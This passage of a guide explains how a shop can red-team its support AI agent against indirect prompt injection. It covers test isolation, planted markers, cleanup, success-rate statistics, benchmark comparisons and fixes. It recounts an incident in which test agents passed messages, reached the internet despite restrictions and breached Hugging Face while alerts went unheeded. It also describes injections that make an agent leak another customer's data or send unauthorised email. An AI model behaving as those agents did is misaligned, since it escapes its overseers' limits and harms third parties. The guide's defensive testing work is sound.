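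OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to the evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The package service broke down on 4 July under heavy use by the agents. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The people who led the response in July did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

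OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the decision on 27 June rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI has since barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled cache for certain work. Two independent layers now restrict the tests' network access. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt whole groups of tests and to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

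OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible for this incident, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says staff used hindsight during the investigation to improve the monitor's detection of these behaviours. It is harder to know how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar ones.

### What the test environment needs

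These failures lead to a few requirements for the shop. They apply even though the shop's agent is less capable than the models in the cybersecurity tests, because it can use its email and web tools without breaking into anything.

The test network should block all outgoing traffic except to a short list of destinations. The list has to include the services the agent reaches indirectly, because the web tool, the attachment converter, the logging service and the program that displays answers may each have their own internet connection. Blocking only the agent's machine isn't enough, as OpenAI's package service shows.

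If the model runs on its provider's servers, the test can't be completely offline, because the surrounding program needs to reach the model. The agent's tools don't need that connection. The shop can put the model connection in a separate component that accepts requests only from the surrounding program and sends them only to the provider. The tester should turn off web search and any other tools that the provider runs on its own servers, since their connections don't pass through the shop's firewall.

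#### Stand-ins for outside services

The shop can replace each outside service with a stand-in under its control. Besides the email recorder, it needs a small server that returns invented parcel records, and a local website with copies of a few manufacturers' manuals.

Internet standards reserve domain names ending in .test for testing, so nobody can register one on the public internet. If every invented company, website and email address uses that ending, a name collision like Irregular's can't send the agent to a real domain. Searching the web for each invented name would be slower and less reliable.

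Stand-ins also have to let the agent finish its work. If a ticket asks about a parcel and the invented shipping server has no record of it, a persistent agent may look elsewhere. OpenAI found this pattern on a much larger scale in its cybersecurity evaluation of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The tester should therefore try each ticket without a marker and confirm that the agent can answer it or hand it to a person.

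#### Checking the boundary before the run

A pilot test is a poor way to find an open connection. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose the chance is exactly one in 10,000 and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no incident in 1,000 pilot runs is then

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The pilot would miss the problem about nine times in ten. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate depends heavily on the setup. A direct connection attempt reveals an open network immediately, regardless of what the agent would have done with it.

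To run this check, the tester sets up a server outside the test network and tries to reach it from the agent's machine and from every service the agent can use. The tester tries to reach the server by name, by IP address and through a redirect from a permitted page. All of these attempts should fail. A request to one of the stand-ins should succeed, which shows that the other attempts didn't fail simply because the network was disconnected.

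The tester should repeat the check before each batch of runs and after any change to the environment. Someone other than the person who configured the network should read the results. At Irregular, either organisation involved could have caught the mistake, but neither knew the machines were online.

#### A person who can stop the test

Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it while it runs. That person needs a way to cut the agent's network connection and cancel its service account's tokens without asking anyone else. Closing the chat window may not be enough, because a tool call or a second agent could still be running.

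Irregular's agents were hard to monitor because they were supposed to attack things, so even their normal logs looked suspicious. The shop's test is easier to monitor because it should only produce traffic to a handful of known stand-ins, and any attempt to reach another destination deserves attention.

The decision on 27 June shows that an alert isn't much use if the person who receives it has to prove that the test is dangerous before stopping it. The shop can instead require the run to end immediately when any stop condition is met, and let the tester restart only after explaining what happened. Stopping does little harm because the shop's customers don't depend on the test copy. Before inserting the first marker, the tester should practise a stop and time how long the last tool call takes to finish.

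### The scope document for the support agent

The shop's first test covers the paths that ranked highest on its map. The entries below, with names and dates added, would fit on two pages.

| Field | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a customer's text make the agent reveal another customer's data or send unauthorised email? |
| Owner and dates | One named member of staff, five working days |
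| Versions | Model, prompt, tool definitions, tool server versions, index snapshot, chunk size, number of results retrieved, reranker and ATLAS release 2026.07 |
| Attacker positions | Member of the public and customer |
| Paths | Live tickets, resolved tickets and memory |
| Starting points | Whole chain first, then saved contexts |
| Goals | Account B's phrase reaches account A, or the email recorder receives the fixed phrase |
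| Forbidden effects | Contact with real customers, access to their data, changes to real deliveries, planted instructions in the live index |
| Accounts | Customer accounts A and B, a test mailbox, and a copy of the agent's service account |
| Markers | A different random string for each field, the sum instruction and the fixed phrase |
| Third parties | No calls to the shipping company, and written confirmation that the model and hosting providers permit the test |
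| Network | Outgoing traffic blocked, except to listed stand-ins and through the separate model connection |
| Boundary check | Connection attempts from every service before each batch, with a second person reading the results |
| Logging | Context, retrieval results, tool calls, permission decisions, memory writes and network connections |
| Stop conditions | Traffic to an unlisted destination, real personal data or credentials in a log, a marker outside the test, or a log that stops recording |
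| People who can stop it | The tester and one member of IT staff, with telephone numbers |
| Removal | A register of planted items, with the date and evidence of removal for each |

The plan for measuring results sets the number of attempts, which can go in an appendix. A few of the other fields need more than a line.

The shop should record the exact model identifier and the date of each run, because a provider may update a model without changing the name on the shop's settings page. If any version changes during the week, the tester should report results from before and after the change separately.

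The copied service account needs the same broad permissions as the original, but only over a store of invented tickets. If the tester restricted it to account A's tickets for safety, the agent could not open account B's ticket, and the test would miss the weakness the shop wants to find. The copied account's token must not work on the live system.

The shop can test most of its agent without the shipping company's permission by replacing the shipping server with a stand-in. To test the real server, the shop needs written consent from the company that specifies the address, the accounts and the times, and names a contact who can confirm whether unexpected activity belongs to the test. If the agent reaches anyone else's server, it does so without consent. The Record notes that the Irregular incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws.

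All logs should use the same clock and session identifier. The tester should also decide how long to keep them, because they could accidentally capture real customer data. If that happens, the tester can stop the run, restrict access to the affected log and tell the person responsible for data protection before copying anything into a report.

#### Removing planted content

The tester should keep a register of each marker's random string, location and planting time from the start. If the test is stopped, the tester should save the logs and a copy of the affected index or memory before cleaning up, since cleanup could destroy the evidence. OpenAI preserved the storage of its damaged package service for this reason when it took the service offline.

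The order of removal matters. If the tester deletes a chunk from the index but leaves the resolved ticket in place, the nightly rebuild will put the chunk back. The tester therefore has to:

1. Delete the ticket, page or file at its source, including attachments and drafts.
2. Rebuild the index and search its stored chunks for every random string.
3. Clear caches of search results, fetched pages and answers.
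4. Read the notes that the agent saved during the test and remove any that came from planted content.
5. End open sessions, because their contexts still contain the text.
6. Ask the original questions in a new session and check the context log.

The tester should also compare the saved notes with a snapshot from before the test, because a note may no longer contain the marker's string. On a copied system, the tester can simply restore the whole memory from that snapshot.

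Backups may keep a planted ticket for months. The shop may not be able to edit them, so the register should record when each backup expires. If staff restore a backup before then, they should repeat the search.

The tester also has to clean up between runs as well as at the end of the week. If a note from Monday's test is still in memory on Tuesday, the agent may follow the old marker, and the tester could mistake that for a success of the new one. Restoring the index, memory and ticket store from the same clean snapshot before each independent run prevents this. If a test measures persistence, such as whether a note affects a later session, the scope should specify which store carries over, and the tester should reset everything else.

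## Measuring results, choosing fixes and testing again

After a week of testing, the furniture shop has logs from several hundred sessions. Testers usually summarize such logs with an attack success rate, but the rate can vary widely depending on what they count as an attempt and as a success.

### What to count

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people planted instructions for AI agents to follow. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and chose which attempts to submit for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure, which counts any successful attempt that nobody submitted as a failure.

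The definition of success matters just as much. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the scenario's conditions in about 53% of those, so its published attack success rate is 8.5%. If the shop's agent emails a customer's data to a stranger, the harm is the same whether or not the agent mentions it. The shop should count every such email and record concealment separately.

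A single rate also hides which link in the chain failed, so the report on a test needs four figures, each with its numerator and denominator:

- *content retrieved*: the share of attempts in which the marker entered the context
- *instruction followed*: the share of those attempts in which the agent did what the marker asked
- *harm achieved*: the share of all attempts in which a log or recorder shows the attacker's goal
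- *normal tasks completed*: the share of ordinary tickets, without a marker, that the agent handled correctly

The last figure is there because an agent can appear to resist attacks simply by failing at its work, as the MCP-SafetyBench results suggested.

Programs can produce the first three figures from the logs. A person or another model has to judge whether the agent handled a ticket well. Dziemian and colleagues had a second judge score each final answer from 0 to 10 and required a score above 7, a threshold they based on earlier competitions and did not tune on their own data. If the shop uses a model as a judge, someone should grade a sample by hand without knowing whether each answer came from before or after a fix.

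### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the tester makes 60 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is unlikely but possible, so the test has not ruled out much below 5%. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

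For 60 attempts this gives 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 failed attempts in a row. For a claim that it is below 0.1%, the tester needs nearly 3,000.

An attacker can also repeat attempts. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a rate of 2%, which might look acceptable in a report, 100 attempts give

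1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attacker can easily open 100 tickets at the furniture shop, so a success rate means little unless the report also includes the number of attempts the attacker gets.

### Why variants of one test are not independent

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but sixty attempts may be six wordings of a marker, each run ten times. If the model always treats the same wording the same way, the tester has only six independent results, and the upper bound is 39%.

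Most cases lie somewhere between. A standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per wording and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same wording, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). With *ρ* = 0.3, the 60 attempts are worth about 16, and the bound is about 17%. When every attempt has failed, the logs give no way to estimate *ρ*, so the tester should report the cautious bound of 39% beside the optimistic 4.9%.

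The competition shows how strong the correlation can be. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran each successful attack on the model it had originally worked against, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. People also repeat themselves, and one participant wrote all 63 texts in the largest group of near-identical attacks. Those texts worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

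Twenty wordings run five times each are therefore better than five wordings run twenty times each. A second person should write some of the wordings, and the report should give the number of wordings that succeeded at least once.

Correlation also means a persistent attacker gains less from repetition than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results for up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat has figures for an agent that controls a computer through its screen, running on Opus 4.6 without added safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers two later models. The last column below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

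| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Differences between scenarios would produce this pattern. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success in half of an agent's scenarios and the other half are immune. The average success rate per attempt is 2%, but over 100 attempts on one scenario, the attacker succeeds at least once 98% of the time in the weak half and never in the other, for an average of 49%. That average understates the risk, because an attacker who finds out which scenarios are weak can target only those.

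### How current evaluations measure injection

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, was an early benchmark for agents that call tools. It scores whether the agent completes the user's task as well as whether the attacker's goal is achieved. According to Dziemian and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, it doesn't cover coding agents or agents that control a screen, and it isn't regularly updated. A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it has dropped two of its own older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, leaving little room to show a difference.

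#### Public competitions

Competitions avoid this problem by rewarding people for inventing new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. In the two categories closest to the shop's concerns, indirect attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time for breaches of confidentiality and 36.8% for prohibited actions. These percentages must use a narrower count than all attempts, or a different kind of average, because the competition's roughly 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of 1.8 million. On a selected set of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

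The 2026 competition had 464 participants and 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that controlled a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). The lower rates don't show that agents improved between the two competitions, because the later one required participants to conceal their attacks in most scenarios and counted attempts differently.

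Attackers in the 2026 competition knew more than a stranger writing to the furniture shop would, because they could read the conversation leading up to their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't respond to the agent's answer in the same conversation. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the competition, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so the organisers were not independent of the companies whose models they tested.

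#### System cards

The table shows recent injection results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with the older model first in each pair. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the 2026 competition.

| Models | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate | Who tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | 1 | 3.77%, 0.21% | OpenAI (self-reported) |
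| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 15 | 27.0%, 8.5% | Gray Swan, published by OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark attacks | 1 | 0.5%, 0.2% | Gray Swan, published by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark attacks | 15 | 5.5%, 2.0% | Gray Swan, published by Anthropic |

OpenAI's two results for Astra differ by a factor of 40, partly because one test allowed a single attempt and the other allowed fifteen. The difference in attackers may also contribute. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach both to train and to test Astra, so the internal result partly measures resistance to the kind of attack Astra was trained on. Gray Swan's attacks came from people in a public competition and are probably a better guide to how Astra would handle text written by an outsider.

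Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% is unreliable because the two companies' results give different figures for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rate within 15 attempts is 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in the comparison that Schneier on Security reproduces, so the attacks, settings or model versions must have differed. It is safer to compare results within one card than between cards.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. If each scenario were one independent attempt, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. Such results depend heavily on the test. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that in a different coding test, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against its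 successor, Opus 4.8. The attacker in that test was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that adapts to the model. Opus 4.8 is not necessarily weaker, but the earlier result clearly did not settle how Claude models handle injections in code.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation in the card. It also warns that the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Both developers have since announced or released newer models. Anthropic announced two on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. A shop that switches to one of these models needs to check the results for that exact model and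 then run its own test.

#### What this means for retesting

Defences with reported attack success rates at or near zero have failed when attackers adapted to them, so a retest that only replays the old markers can't show that a fix will stop an attacker who adapts to it. The tester should replay the old markers to check that the fix does what the shop intended, then write new ones with full knowledge of the fix.

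The saved markers should include those that got through the strongest model the shop has tried, because a set that got through only a weak model could make almost any replacement look secure. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked on Opus 4.5.

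### Fixes that act on several paths

Source permissions protect the index, and hiding images protects the answer. Other fixes work no matter where the planted text comes from, but they differ in what they protect and in what they stop the agent from doing.

| Fix | Measured or expected protection | What the shop may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to resist injection | Within 15 attempts, 27.0% fell to 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra) and 5.5% to 2.0% (Opus 4.8 to Opus 5) | Any tasks the new model handles worse |
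| Filters and other safeguards around the model | 7.03% fell to 2.09% per attempt (Opus 4.8, coding), and 78.6% to 57.1% within 200 attempts (Opus 4.6, screen control) | Genuine tickets that a filter blocks |
| Narrower permissions | The software refuses every forbidden call, if the check works | Tasks that needed the wider access |
| Untrusted text cannot choose actions | Planted text cannot add a step, but can supply false information | Tasks whose steps depend on what the text says |

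*Model training* reduces attack success on every path at once without changing the rest of the agent. But it doesn't reduce the rate to zero, and general ability is a poor basis for choosing a model that resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between attack success and scores on a test of scientific knowledge (*r* = −0.31), and it was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the knowledge test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

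*Filters* look for planted instructions before the model reads them or check the model's output. Microsoft combines its Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the context, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The figures in the table are for Anthropic's safeguards as a whole, so a filter alone may do less. They also suggest that a large reduction per attempt may not stop a persistent attacker, although the two results come from different models and tasks. Filters can also delay customers, since wrongly blocking 1% of 3,000 genuine tickets a month would leave 30 people waiting for staff.

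Telling the model to ask for approval has a less certain effect. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions could cause an agent to make mistakes. Adding a confirmation policy to the instructions cut unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.5% with the policy and 4.3% without it. The test did not measure injection, but it shows that a rule the model must apply itself can work well for one model and hardly at all for another, so the shop can have its software require approval instead.

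*Narrower permissions* apply no matter what the model does, so the tester can check them with a few direct calls instead of hundreds of attack attempts. They don't prevent harm the agent can cause with the permissions it keeps, such as giving false advice.

#### CaMeL and related designs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the agent decides what to do by dividing the work between two language models. The planner never sees the results of tool calls, and the other model reads these untrusted results but makes no decisions (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026).

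Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to send a customer the assembly guide for a recent order. The planner turns the request into a short program that looks up the order, finds the guide and emails it to the customer. The reading model may extract the product's name from the customer's ticket. If the ticket also contains an instruction to email a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a further check on each tool call that takes account of where the data came from. The shop could use it to require that every recipient's address come from the order record rather than a ticket.

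Planted text can still corrupt the values that pass through the program. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes attacks on control flow, which give the agent a different task, from attacks on data flow, which feed false content into the right task. For example, a ticket with the wrong product name would make the agent send the wrong guide. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also points out that the design uses a restricted form of Python for its plans, and that some features of this language make it hard to prove in advance where data can go.

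Planning only from trusted requests would limit what the support agent can do, because the requests it receives are normally tickets from strangers. The shop could write fixed plans for common requests, such as finding a parcel or sending a guide, and let the reading model choose among them. Staff would handle tickets that fitted none of the plans. Before building anything, the shop can estimate the lost function by sorting a month of old tickets by hand and counting those that no plan would cover. A coding agent would lose more, since it could not install a project by following steps it had just read in a readme.

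Other designs borrow the same idea. PYMNTS describes Microsoft's FIDES as a way to prevent indirect injection by controlling how information flows through an agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* applies CaMeL's division to a monitor, with one role reading the untrusted content and another giving the verdict. Adding a monitor leaves the agent unchanged, so it might suit an organisation that can't rebuild its agent, but a monitor can only report or block what it detects.

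### The support agent's findings

Suppose the shop's test, run within the limits of its scope document, produced these invented results:

| Test | Attempts | Marker in context | Instruction followed | Harm achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live ticket asks for account B's phrase | 100 | 100 | 24 | 15 |
| Live ticket asks for an email to a test address | 100 | 100 | 25 | 12 |
| Resolved ticket asks for an email to a test address | 250 | 100 | 22 | 11 |
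| Live ticket asks the agent to save a note | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The agent also handled 184 of 200 ordinary tickets correctly, or 92%.

In the first row, the tester used 20 wordings five times each. The agent opened account B's ticket 24 times and put the phrase in its answer to account A 15 times. All 15 successes came from four wordings, so the attempts can't be treated as independent. If they were independent, a 95% interval for the rate of harm would be about 9% to 24%. For the share of wordings that work, four out of 20 gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 44%. The shop doesn't need a more precise figure, because even the low end is too high for a public ticket form.

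When the pipeline retrieved the marker, the model followed it about as often in resolved tickets as in live ones. The overall rate of harm from resolved tickets was lower, at 4.4%, only because the pipeline often didn't retrieve the marker.

The memory test tried 12 wordings five times each, and none of the 60 attempts saved a note. The upper bound on the success rate is 4.9% if all 60 attempts were independent and 22% if only the wordings were. The findings should record this path as "no success in 60 attempts", with both bounds, and not as safe.

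#### Choosing one fix

The shop decides to tie the agent's permissions to the ticket. At the start of each session, the surrounding program issues a token that can read only the tickets of the customer who opened the current ticket, and can send email only to that customer's address. This change covers all three tests that caused harm. If another customer's question brings up a planted ticket, the agent can still follow the instruction in it, but the email can't reach the attacker.

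A more resistant model would also help, and the shop may want one anyway. But even if it cut the rate to 2%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Fixed plans in the style of CaMeL would protect against more, but they would require a rebuild and create more work for staff.

#### The retest

The tester restores the clean snapshot, changes only the permissions, and repeats the same markers the same number of times. If the shop also changed its model that week, nobody could tell which change had affected the results. A colleague who knows how the token works then writes two new tests.

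| Test | Harm before the fix | Harm after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Live ticket asks for account B's phrase | 15 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Live ticket asks for an email to a test address | 12 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Resolved ticket asks for an email to a test address | 11 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| New: resolved ticket asks for a web request containing a phrase from the customer's ticket | Not tested | 14 of 250 |
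| New: live ticket asks for a phrase from B's resolved ticket, which is in the index | Not tested | 7 of 100 |

In the three repeated tests, the model still tried to follow the marker about as often as before. If it had stopped trying, the zeros would not show whether the new permissions worked. The tester also tried to use the session's token to request account B's ticket directly and to email the test address, but the software refused both calls. Together with the logs, these refusals are stronger evidence than the zeros alone.

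The new tests show that the web tool can still send data out and that the index still contains every customer's resolved tickets. The token doesn't cover either problem, and the shop records them as two new findings. Restricting the web tool to manufacturers' sites should fix the first, and restricting each customer's searches to help articles and that customer's own tickets should fix the second. Both findings stay open until another retest.

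The agent now handles 178 of the 200 ordinary tickets correctly, six fewer than before. Eight tickets that used to succeed now fail, and two that used to fail now succeed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so the counts alone don't prove a loss. The logs prove one, because in six of the eight failures the token blocked the lookup of an order that someone other than the customer, such as a partner, had placed. The shop decides to send those tickets to staff.

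#### When to test again

The shop doesn't have to repeat the whole test after every change. Each event below affects particular links in the chain.

| Event | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model, or the shop changes the model or prompt | All markers from saved contexts, and the ordinary tickets |
| The index gets a new source, chunk size, embedding model or reranker | Whole-chain tests of the index, with new saved contexts |
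| A tool, its definition or its server changes | The acceptance test, and any test in which that tool could send or change something |
| The agent's account or tokens get different permissions | Direct calls with the new permissions, and the ordinary tickets |
| The agent gets a new way to save notes or pass work to another agent | Memory and hand-over tests |
| Someone publishes an attack on a similar agent, or the shop has an incident | New markers for the same weakness, on every path that could carry them |
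| Six months pass without a full test | Everything, with new wordings |

Model updates will probably be the most frequent trigger for retesting. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks later. The shop can automate the saved-context tests, run them overnight before it accepts an update, and keep the previous model available in case results get worse.
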